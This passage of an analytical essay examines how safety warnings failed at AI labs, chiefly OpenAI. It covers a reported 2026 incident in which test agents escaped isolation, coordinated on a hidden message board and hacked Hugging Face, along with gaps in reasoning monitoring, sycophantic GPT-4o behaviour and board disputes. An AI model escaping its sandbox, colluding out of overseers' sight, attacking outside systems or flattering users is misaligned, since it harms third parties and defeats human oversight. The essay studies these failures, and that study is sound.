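Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation, quotes OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as saying that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". He still expected OpenAI to run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A CEO with this attitude may handle a warning differently from one who shares the safety team's assumptions, even if both spend the same amount of time on it.

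The same investigation found that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, received about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. OpenAI had pledged 20% in 2023, and Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in 2024. Granting the computing power would have taken very little of any executive's time. Unless the reported figures are badly wrong, leaders gave safety less than they had promised because they wanted the computing power for something else.

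### Robinson and the sprint between launches

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led its safety team's work on transparency. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, he also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, then resigned and explained why in an essay that The Atlantic published on 3 October 2026.

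The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarizes Robinson as arguing that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care, and that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough". This is close to a claim about attention. Robinson was unusually well placed to judge, because whoever leads a safety report has to collect findings from many teams and knows which ones arrive late.

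Twelve reports in three and a half years is an average of one every three and a half months, but the recent pace was faster because OpenAI's launches became much more frequent during his time there. Each report would have required weeks of work before the launch. Someone who starts the next report as soon as the last one is finished has no time to ask whether the method still makes sense.

In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, said his colleagues "work hard, and try to make good choices". He instead blamed the company, which had "thrived by trial and error" and was now building systems whose errors could be much more serious. In an interview with NPR's Scott Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he called this trial-and-error culture broken.

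Robinson wants labs to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with backup systems so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. This doesn't depend on the CEO having more free time, because it assumes that people will sometimes be tired, hurried or wrong and has another person or system catch their errors. Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's own rules, also argued that new rules and legislation alone would not be enough.

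OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Robinson, because practices can improve while the time for using them shrinks. OpenAI's actions around that time are a better answer. The News International also reports that the company had dropped a new model after finding safety problems in tests and had stopped training its most advanced models, neither of which it would have done if it always put the next launch first. Robinson might reply that both decisions followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organizations' systems, so the company was still learning by trial and error.

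His account therefore supports both explanations, at different levels of the company. Staff lacked time to be careful because their leaders had chosen a fast series of launches. Group Captain Baber was in a similar position with the Nimrod's safety case.

### The three dismissed researchers

A few days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They set out their side in a letter to three oversight groups, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they describe three rather different cases.

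- **Korbak** was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He said that OpenAI told him by word of mouth that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of trouble. He said that he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
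- **Wang** had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI disputes the researchers' account. The company said the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

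The two sides contradict each other most directly on whether the rules were clear. The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented, with internal policies "being developed in real time". OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the dated policies and the kind of information each person mishandled. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, similarly thought that the public needed to know what sort of information could justify such a drastic step, though he also thought that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets.

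The letter's main complaint is closer to governance friction, since it describes staff who could not tell what they were allowed to share and now have to guess. It doesn't say that leaders were too busy for safety. If Balesni is right about his meetings with directors and executives, some of them were giving time to a fairly technical safety question. Balesni, who has an obvious stake in the matter, went further on social media and gave the priorities explanation, writing that OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests" of the company.

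Whoever is right, the firings probably reduced the time available for safety. Korbak had been investigating why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. His colleagues must now finish that work without him or drop it. Managers also spent time on an investigation, public statements and an internal memo while the company was still notifying organizations about what its agents had done. If the remaining researchers become more cautious about talking to outsiders, as the letter predicts, each exchange with an evaluator will need more approvals and take longer.

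### What each account blames

| Account | Main complaint | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o testers, 2024 | About a week of testing before a fixed launch date | Priorities, which left staff short of time |
| OpenAI testers, 2025 | Days instead of months, with rivals close behind | Competitive pressure, which left staff short of time |
| Superalignment team, as the New Yorker reported | Far less computing power than promised | Priorities |
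| Robinson, 2026 | Launches too close together, and a culture of trial and error | Priorities, which left staff short of time |
| Letter from the dismissed researchers, 2026 | Unclear rules and shifting norms | Governance friction |
| Balesni's own statement, 2026 | Short-term corporate interests put before safety | Priorities |

When these people complained about time, they meant the time that testers and report writers had under deadlines set by leaders. None of them said that an executive or director wanted to study a safety question but lacked the time. Competitive pressure works through the same deadlines. A CEO may bring a release forward because of a rival's launch, even though the launch doesn't take up the CEO's own time.

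This leaves fairly weak evidence that top executives are short of attention, partly because testers know how many days a test lasted but rarely know whether the CEO had the time and energy to read the results carefully. Executives also have little reason to admit that they approved a model without understanding it.

When staff run short of time for a safety review, leaders can too. If testers deliver their findings two days before a launch, the CEO has at most two days to consider them, even if the CEO's calendar was empty the month before. Leaders can fix this by moving the launch date, so the remedy still depends on their priorities.

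### Who speaks up

Most of the people behind these accounts had left, lost their jobs or spoken anonymously to reporters. Employees who think reviews get plenty of time have little reason to contact a journalist, and those who disagree risk losing their jobs if they do. The accounts can therefore show that something happened at OpenAI, but they are weak evidence of how many employees share the complaints. Almost all of them concern OpenAI, and similar complaints may exist at Anthropic without having become public.

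Some readers were also suspicious of Robinson's essay because of his wealth. 爱范儿 quotes online commenters who wanted anyone resigning on grounds of conscience to disclose how much company stock they held and had sold, and who joked that people discover their principles once they are rich. Disclosure would be useful, but someone who still owns OpenAI shares has a motive to stay quiet, because they would normally lose money if criticism damaged the company. Wealth may explain why Robinson could afford to speak, but it doesn't make what he said less likely to be true.

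In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a petition calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, 394 of them worked at OpenAI, which suggests that worry about the pace was common inside the company and not limited to a few disgruntled people who had left. However, the petition asked the whole industry to slow down, and it isn't evidence of how long anyone in charge of a release spends on the decision.

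## What lab postmortems show about missed warnings

Labs usually publish a postmortem when an incident has become public anyway. The better ones give dates for what staff saw and did, so a reader can work out where a warning went astray. To have any effect, a warning has to get through four steps:

1. **Notice.** Somebody sees that something is wrong.
2. **Pass on.** That person tells someone with the authority to act, which engineers call escalation.
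3. **Understand.** The person with authority grasps what the warning means.
4. **Act.** That person stops, delays or changes something.

If each step works nine times out of ten, about a third of warnings still fail, since 0.9⁴ is 0.66.

The step at which a warning fails is a clue to the cause. A lost channel blocks the second step, a shortage of time mainly affects the third and fourth, and leaders' priorities mainly affect the fourth. This is only a rough guide, because leaders also influence the early steps, for instance by deciding how much monitoring to fund.

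### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which work through a task on their own using software tools, and kept them in environments that were supposed to be isolated. Some got out and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, is mostly about what the agents did. Its few passages about people give this history:

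| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say |
| Saturday 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test, again with a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
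| Sunday 5 July | An internal service had failed, and responders found signs of a serious break-in | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a security breach the day before | They contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| Sunday 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | They began stopping the tests, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

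From the first sighting to the alert that finally led somewhere took 54 days.

In late May, the warning got through the first step and probably failed at the second. OpenAI has not named the team or said whether it filed a report, told a colleague or thought the matter unimportant. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary issued with the technical report, OpenAI writes only that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders of the July response. That could also be true if a leader received a message about it in May but did not take it in.

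On 27 June, the responders knew about the message board. They explained the alert as hacking produced by a hacking test, and on-call staff advised against stopping the test. Presumably someone with the power to decide received this advice, but OpenAI does not say who, or whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test themselves. Nine days later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the message board existed, though people doing incident response had already investigated it. The June warning seems not to have reached the leaders of the responders' own function, which is harder to excuse than the failure in May to pass a warning between teams, a common problem in large companies.

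The responders of 5 July worked diligently through the Independence Day weekend. They found evidence of a break-in, closed the routes they knew about and told the maker of the affected software. But they treated the problem as a break-in and fixed it as one. In Ocasio's terms, they noticed the issue and encoded it wrongly. They did not explain why agents that should have been working separately were helping one another. Rebuilding the service incidentally wiped the message board, but within a day of the tests restarting, the agents had internet access and a new board.

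METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, reports roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Despite this activity, OpenAI's staff raised no alarm in that period, so the handling failed at the first step. Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did and had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

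OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But an internal team had seen agents misbehaving about 46 days before the breach, and responders had looked into the message board 14 days before it. Either observation would have given the company far more warning than the new monitoring, had it reached the right person.

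Acting in May might have saved time, and if OpenAI had also stopped training the model it later tested in July, those tests might have involved a less troublesome one. The agents that built the new message board in July came from a model that OpenAI had been training while the earlier board was in use. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication between agents became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to this model. The benefit of stopping is uncertain because OpenAI was training several models at the time, and the May observation may have concerned a different one.

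### Several small warnings

Each of these signals could be read as harmless. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to act like hackers, so odd network activity is roughly what a responder would expect.

An example with invented numbers shows how sensible people can each dismiss a warning that would alarm anyone who had all the evidence. Suppose that staff start out thinking there is a 1% chance that the agents are seriously out of control, which is odds of 1 to 99. Each odd observation is five times as likely if the agents are out of control as if they are not. By Bayes' rule, the odds after k independent observations are

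(1/99) × 5ᵏ

| Observations a person knows about | Probability that the agents are out of control |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 56% |

Three people who each know about one observation will each put the chance of danger at 5%. Someone who knows about all three will think danger is more likely than not. OpenAI's real observations were not independent, because the message board appeared in both May and June, so the actual increase would have been smaller. The three people in this example underestimate the danger because none of them has all the evidence, not because they are careless or short of time.

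It might have been right to stop the test even at a 5% chance of a breach. Pausing is worthwhile when the probability of a disaster exceeds the harm from pausing divided by the harm from the disaster. If a breach is 50 times as bad as a few days without hacking tests, the threshold is 2%. On-call staff who wait until they are fairly sure have set the threshold too high, an easy mistake when the harm from pausing is visible and immediate.

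In June, OpenAI seems to have lacked a person whose job was to collect odd observations from different teams and ask what they had in common. Sending every oddity to the head of security instead would only give that person too much to read.

### What the outside investigators could not examine

The Decoder reported that METR called for independent investigations of root causes soon after the breach became public. OpenAI allowed a narrower investigation. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits, and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. Almost all of these dated from 7 July or later, after three of the chances to catch the problem had passed.

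The agreement also excluded the subjects that matter most for a history of warnings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists them: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how good OpenAI's investigation was and whether its planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed.

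METR acknowledged that, although it refused payment, it depends on good relations with labs and does not want to discourage them from inviting investigators. It said these considerations had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stood by its conclusions.

The independent report describes the agents' thinking in great detail but includes almost nothing about the staff's. OpenAI's report does not fill the gap. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that it contains essentially no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than its findings. That may be an overstatement, given the findings, but an airline crash inquiry would also be inadequate if it interviewed nobody in the control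 tower.

OpenAI wrote on 26 August that it was still reviewing the "process and operating practices" behind its response. It conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### The emails to executives

On 29 September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no extra security measures.

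The executives replied to the emails and gave a reason, so they did not exactly ignore them, despite the headline. The warning had been passed on and at least partly understood, and it failed at the fourth step. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Gary Marcus (2026), a persistent critic of the AI industry, took this as proof of greed and called for new management. Greed isn't needed to explain the decision, because an executive can sincerely believe that a risk is too small to justify a delay. But it is a clear case of leaders choosing speed after being told about the problem.

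It was also a different kind of warning from the one in May. The employees had a general worry about monitoring, whereas the internal team had seen particular agents doing something forbidden. Better monitoring might not have covered the tests that went wrong. The newspaper saw the emails, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' account.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and realizes that it must improve faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The channels are not really in dispute, since the two employees reached top executives without difficulty, but doing so did not help them.

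In the same newspaper investigation, employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that its CEO, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved, according to 凤凰网's Chinese account, *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). If so, Altman had delegated, as a busy CEO should, and his schedule probably had little direct effect on what happened in June and July. It is unknown whether Brockman or Stuckey heard about the 27 June alert before the breach.

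### The flattering chatbot

The executives who received the emails have left no account of how they weighed them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes another such decision in more detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published its account four days later.

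Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company also asks experienced staff to chat with each new model, and some of them thought this one felt "slightly off".

The people in charge knew that a few testers had subjective concerns about the update. OpenAI says they faced an explicit choice about whether to hold it back for that reason despite its good results. They launched it, and OpenAI now calls that "the wrong call".

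The failure came mostly at the last step, but understanding was also a problem. By OpenAI's account, the testers were mainly worried about tone and style, and none specifically reported sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The New York Times published a somewhat different account from employees in November 2025. They said the team that checks ChatGPT's manner had found this version too eager to validate users, while leaders were impressed that people who tried it were more likely to come back every day. If that is right, the warning was clearer than OpenAI admitted, and leaders gave more weight to a commercial measure.

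More time before the launch would have helped only if OpenAI's leaders had taken the testers' unease seriously and used the time to look into it. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy. With another week, somebody might have turned the testers' vague feeling into 50 examples of bad answers, which are much harder to dismiss. Another week of the same user trial would have achieved nothing, because people often like flattery and would have kept rating it highly.

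OpenAI's rules let it block a launch over a failed safety test, but those tests mostly dealt with malicious users. It used its measures of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. A tester who felt uneasy about a model's personality therefore had no power to stop a launch. OpenAI has since promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement. That promise did not cover the agents in June 2026, because they were in an internal test and not being launched.

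The GPT-4o launch and the May sighting at OpenAI call for different fixes. The testers' unease about GPT-4o reached the decision-makers, so a better channel would not have helped. OpenAI needed to give that unease more weight. The May sighting apparently never reached them, which suggests that OpenAI needed a better channel, but nobody can say how much weight the decision-makers would have given it.

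In both cases, OpenAI's staff moved quickly once they were convinced. They saw by Sunday 27 April 2025 that the update was not behaving as intended, changed the model's instructions late that night and began the full withdrawal on Monday. In July 2026 they began stopping the hacking tests soon after looking into the alert of 19 July. This speed is only limited evidence against a severe shortage of time, since almost any organization will put other work aside in a crisis. A shortage is more likely to affect how people treat the ambiguous signals that come before a crisis.

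### Anthropic, xAI and Google

Other labs' postmortems are a skewed sample because they tend to cover product failures, where the public could see the harm. 凤凰网 reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed cases of models escaping from tests and attacking other systems. Those cases would make a better comparison than anything below.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three technical faults that made some of Claude's answers worse. The first began on 5 August. Users soon complained, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing their reports from the usual complaints. On 29 August, a routine change to how it distributed work among its servers made the first fault much more common. Complaints jumped, but engineers did not immediately connect the increase to the change. They fixed the fault on 4 September.

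The complaints reached Anthropic, but the company failed to understand them. It blamed tests that were too noisy to pick up the decline, privacy rules that limited engineers' access to conversations, and three overlapping faults that produced a confusing mixture of symptoms. The case is about quality and has little to do with safety, but it closely resembles what happened at OpenAI in the summer. People had several pieces of evidence, but for weeks nobody could fit them together.

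xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two failures in two months with its chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed the bot's instructions without authorization and had got around the usual review. The people who might have noticed the problem in advance never saw the change. xAI promised stricter checks and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

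Less than eight weeks later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI said an update had activated unwanted instructions for about 16 hours, including one telling the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI didn't say in its apology whether any employee had raised a concern beforehand. Musk presented Grok 4, a major new model, on the evening after the offensive posts, so xAI's senior staff were presumably very busy that week. Of these cases, this one comes closest to showing a competing demand on leaders' time, though xAI didn't connect the launch to the posts. Someone had also deliberately written the instruction about offending people, which reflects what xAI wanted Grok to be more than anyone's workload.

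In Google's best-known case, in February 2024, the company stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after it produced historically absurd ones, such as ethnically diverse Nazi-era soldiers. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had also become more cautious than intended. He didn't say who had tested the model or what they had reported. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, later blamed the mistake mostly on a lack of thorough testing.

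| Case | Where the handling failed | The lab's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 sighting | Passing on, probably | Novel behaviour, unclear ownership |
| OpenAI, 27 June and 5 July 2026 | Understanding | Novel behaviour, unclear ownership |
| OpenAI, 8–13 July 2026 | Noticing | Too little monitoring of research tests |
| OpenAI, staff emails | Acting | None, beyond a need to improve faster |
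| OpenAI, GPT-4o update | Acting, and partly understanding | Too much trust in good test results |
| Anthropic, Claude faults | Understanding | Noisy tests, confusing symptoms |
| xAI, May 2025 | Noticing | An unauthorized change that avoided review |
| xAI, July 2025 | Unknown | An update that activated unwanted instructions |
| Google, Gemini images | Unknown, perhaps noticing | Faulty tuning |

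### Were the leaders busy?

None of these labs cited its leaders' workload as a cause. METR thanks OpenAI's staff for their help "during an unusually busy period", but this refers to the weeks after the breach, when the whole company was dealing with the consequences.

The postmortems don't mention managers' workload, but that is not strong evidence that it played no part. Engineers can reconstruct what an agent did from computer logs, which don't record how busy managers were. Lawyers also have reasons to prefer technical explanations, since a company that expects to be sued is unlikely to volunteer that the responsible executive was distracted. Outside counsel took part in OpenAI's response to the breach.

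That same July, OpenAI was preparing Astra for release and reportedly disbanding its preparedness team. But a company that launches a model every few weeks always has other demands on its attention, so this overlap proves very little.

Leaders were most likely to have been short of time from 5 to 7 July, when responders went from an alert to a rebuilt service and restarted tests in about two days, over a holiday weekend. A leader with a free afternoon that Monday might have asked what the agents had been writing to one another. But the alert of 19 July also came on a Sunday, and staff handled it well, so weekends alone don't explain the earlier lapse. Staff may have had more information by then, since Hugging Face had announced its breach three days before.

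### Monitoring, novelty and ownership

Missing monitoring, one of OpenAI's own explanations, accounts well for the events of 8 to 13 July. The company had been checking models' written reasoning mainly when they did coding work for its staff, and much less in research tests. Missing monitoring doesn't explain the earlier lapses, because people had already noticed problems in May and June. If the two employees' emails were about the same gap, it existed partly because executives had decided not to wait for a fix, so the gap was partly a result of the company's priorities.

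Novelty is a fair excuse for misjudging the message board. OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of agents acting offensively without authorization, and few people would have guessed from some odd notes what was coming. But the team in May had also seen forbidden internet access. The isolation was meant partly to keep agents off the internet, so this was an ordinary security problem, and the team didn't need a new theory of agent behaviour to see that it mattered.

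Unclear ownership explains more of the lapses than any other cause would. It would explain why a team could see something alarming in May without the people who ran incident response hearing about it, why the advice of on-call staff settled the matter in June, and why security staff in July repaired the service without calling in colleagues who study how models behave. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and to clarify decision rights, meaning who has the stated authority to make decisions such as stopping a test. A lab's remedies are indirect evidence of what it thinks went wrong, but they are slightly suspect because a new procedure is more comfortable to announce than a named executive's mistake.

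What happened at OpenAI in June looks fairly similar to the Nimrod case in this respect. But OpenAI has not said that these teams ever had a working channel between them, so they may have lacked one from the start rather than lost it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates the warnings to weeks before the incident, but broader concerns about security go back years. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some employees objected to OpenAI's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Those complaints may have been about quite different weaknesses. But one hectic summer can't explain a problem that staff had been raising for nearly four years, during which leaders had many chances to hire people, reassign duties or slow down.

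OpenAI could settle much of this by saying whom the May team told, who received the advice of 27 June, and when Brockman and Stuckey first heard about the message board. Its continuing review should be able to establish all three, even without Korbak and Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that both had worked on the investigation of the breach before their dismissal.

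## Disputes over control at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. Four days later it agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board. Lab postmortems contain almost nothing about how leaders spent their time, but several of the people involved in this dispute have described it under oath in a lawsuit brought by OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk.

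### A year of arguing about empty seats

OpenAI's board shrank from nine members at the start of 2023 to six by the summer, because three directors had left and the rest could not agree on replacements. Willison's *Before Altman's ouster, OpenAI's board was divided and feuding* summarizes a New York Times report that the directors had been fighting for more than a year, notably over these seats. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) condenses an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey that the board deadlocked for a year over which AI safety expert to add, while Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked candidates.

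If this third-hand account is right, the dispute delayed a safety appointment well before the firing. The directors spent time on the safety question of who should help oversee the models, but got no extra oversight. A shortage of time does not explain a year-long deadlock over one seat very well. The board was evenly divided, so the next director might have decided who controlled the company, and neither side had much reason to give way. Zvi Mowshowitz, who defends the firing, points out in *OpenAI #12* (2025) that Altman earlier had enough allies on the board to fill the seats himself, and let three of those allies leave without replacing them.

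The directors also spent a lot of time on Altman. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) describes months of private discussion about his manoeuvring and his openness with them. Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had been thinking about the problem for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo with screenshots, most of them from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and a second memo about Brockman.

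Sutskever also co-led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up that July. He could have spent the time he used collecting screenshots on the team's research. Nobody has said how many days it took, but this is the most direct sign before the firing that the dispute crowded out safety work.

### What the directors say Altman kept from them

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, said in a 2024 podcast that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She testified that this did not surprise her because she "was used to the board not being very informed", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

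Two of the examples concern the safety board that OpenAI ran with Microsoft to review new releases. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting, dates the first to the winter of 2022, when Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. According to TBPN Digest, Altman and Brockman did not mention this in a six-hour meeting of the directors, and one independent director heard about it afterwards in a hallway.

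The meeting lasted six hours, but more time would not have helped if the people who knew about the test had still kept quiet. In Ocasio's terms, the channel from the company to its directors ran through the chief executive. The warning did not reach the directors that way, and the hallway conversation served as an accidental second channel.

The directors' attention still mattered. Toner discovered the missing approvals because she asked for the paperwork, which cannot have taken long. Murati's check was similarly quick. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip the safety board. According to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*, she asked Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and when his account did not match Altman's, she sent the model through the review anyway. In both cases somebody had to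 doubt Altman before asking, so a director who trusted him completely could have had plenty of free time and still not checked.

Accounts of what happened to GPT-4 Turbo conflict. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that at the trial Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked an expert witness to assume that Altman had released the model with no safety review. That assumption contradicts Murati's account. Sutskever included the episode in his memo, but in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* he says he does not know whether the review took place.

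In The Economist in May 2024, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, rejected Toner's account. They pointed out that ChatGPT ran on a model that had been available for more than eight months, and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. The first point is fair, since OpenAI's staff expected little from ChatGPT. But it doesn't address the complaint about the approvals, and Altman had good reason to be forthcoming with directors who had just reviewed his dismissal.

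### Five days in November

OpenAI had three chief executives in about three days: Altman until Friday, then Murati, then Emmett Shear, whom the board announced late on Sunday. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, led the talks between the factions, according to Fortune (2023). The directors explored a merger with OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which at first expressed "excitement" about it, as Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Murati later testified that the company had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

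It is unlikely that anyone in authority read a safety report that week. Fortunately, as far as outsiders know, OpenAI had no new flagship model waiting for approval. It had released a preview of GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November. If the board had fired Altman two weeks earlier, someone would have had to decide during the crisis whether to go ahead with that launch.

OpenAI had promised to open the GPT Store, a marketplace for customized versions of ChatGPT, by the end of November. On 1 December it told developers that the store would have to wait until the new year because "a few unexpected things have been keeping us busy". The store opened on 10 January 2024, about six weeks late. This is a rare case of a lab publicly blaming a delay on other demands on its time, and the delayed work was commercial. Other launches went ahead, including voice conversations for free ChatGPT users on 21 November,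 the day of the deal to bring Altman back.

| | Before the firing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | Due in late November | Opened on 10 January 2024 |
| Voice for free users | Already available to paying users | Released on 21 November, during the crisis |
| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI announced the team in October | First draft published on 18 December |
| Board | Six directors | Three from 29 November, seven from 8 March 2024 |
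| Outside review of the firing | None | 8 December to 8 March |
| Board committee on safety | None | Created on 28 May 2024 |

The Preparedness Framework appeared a month after the firing. The crisis may have delayed the staff writing it by a week or two, but evidently did not stop them. This fits the idea that specialist staff can keep working while their superiors fight. No public record shows that the crisis delayed a safety review, but this is weak evidence that none was late, because OpenAI published a schedule for the GPT Store but not for its safety reviews.

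### A hundred days with three directors

Altman formally returned on 29 November, with a board of Taylor as chairman, Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat (Fortune, 2023). The board stayed at three members for 100 days.

Taylor and Summers also oversaw the inquiry into the firing. Taylor explained in an update published by OpenAI (2023) that they had interviewed several law firms. They chose WilmerHale, which briefed them several times over three months. So two of the three people with power over the chief executive were new to the company and were spending part of their time on the inquiry. The December draft of the Preparedness Framework gave this three-person board the right to reverse the leadership's safety decisions.

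By their own account, Taylor and Summers were in touch with OpenAI almost every day. Sutskever testified that in 2023 he had not dealt very often with Toner or Tasha McCauley, another director who left. The new directors may well have given the company more hours than the old ones did. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience", according to Piedmont Exedra. More hours may not make up for that, because a director who knows little about safety may need days to see a problem that an expert would see in an afternoon.

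In March 2024 OpenAI announced three more directors, Altman's return to the board, an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees, and a new board committee on mission and strategy. The hotline should help with the kind of information gap the old board complained about. The announcement did not mention a safety committee.

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, more than six months after the firing. It had just begun training its next frontier model, and Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the Superalignment team, had resigned two weeks earlier. Altman was one of the committee's first members but left in September. The committee was then chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and had the power to delay a launch.

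The crisis probably made such a committee more likely, because it showed how much the old board had relied on Altman for information. But the resignations came closer to the committee's creation, and a company training much stronger models might have wanted one anyway. If the crisis led to the committee, it was also partly responsible for the half-year without one. OpenAI's directors could have set one up in December and spent the winter learning how the company's safety reviews worked.

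### The case for having the fight

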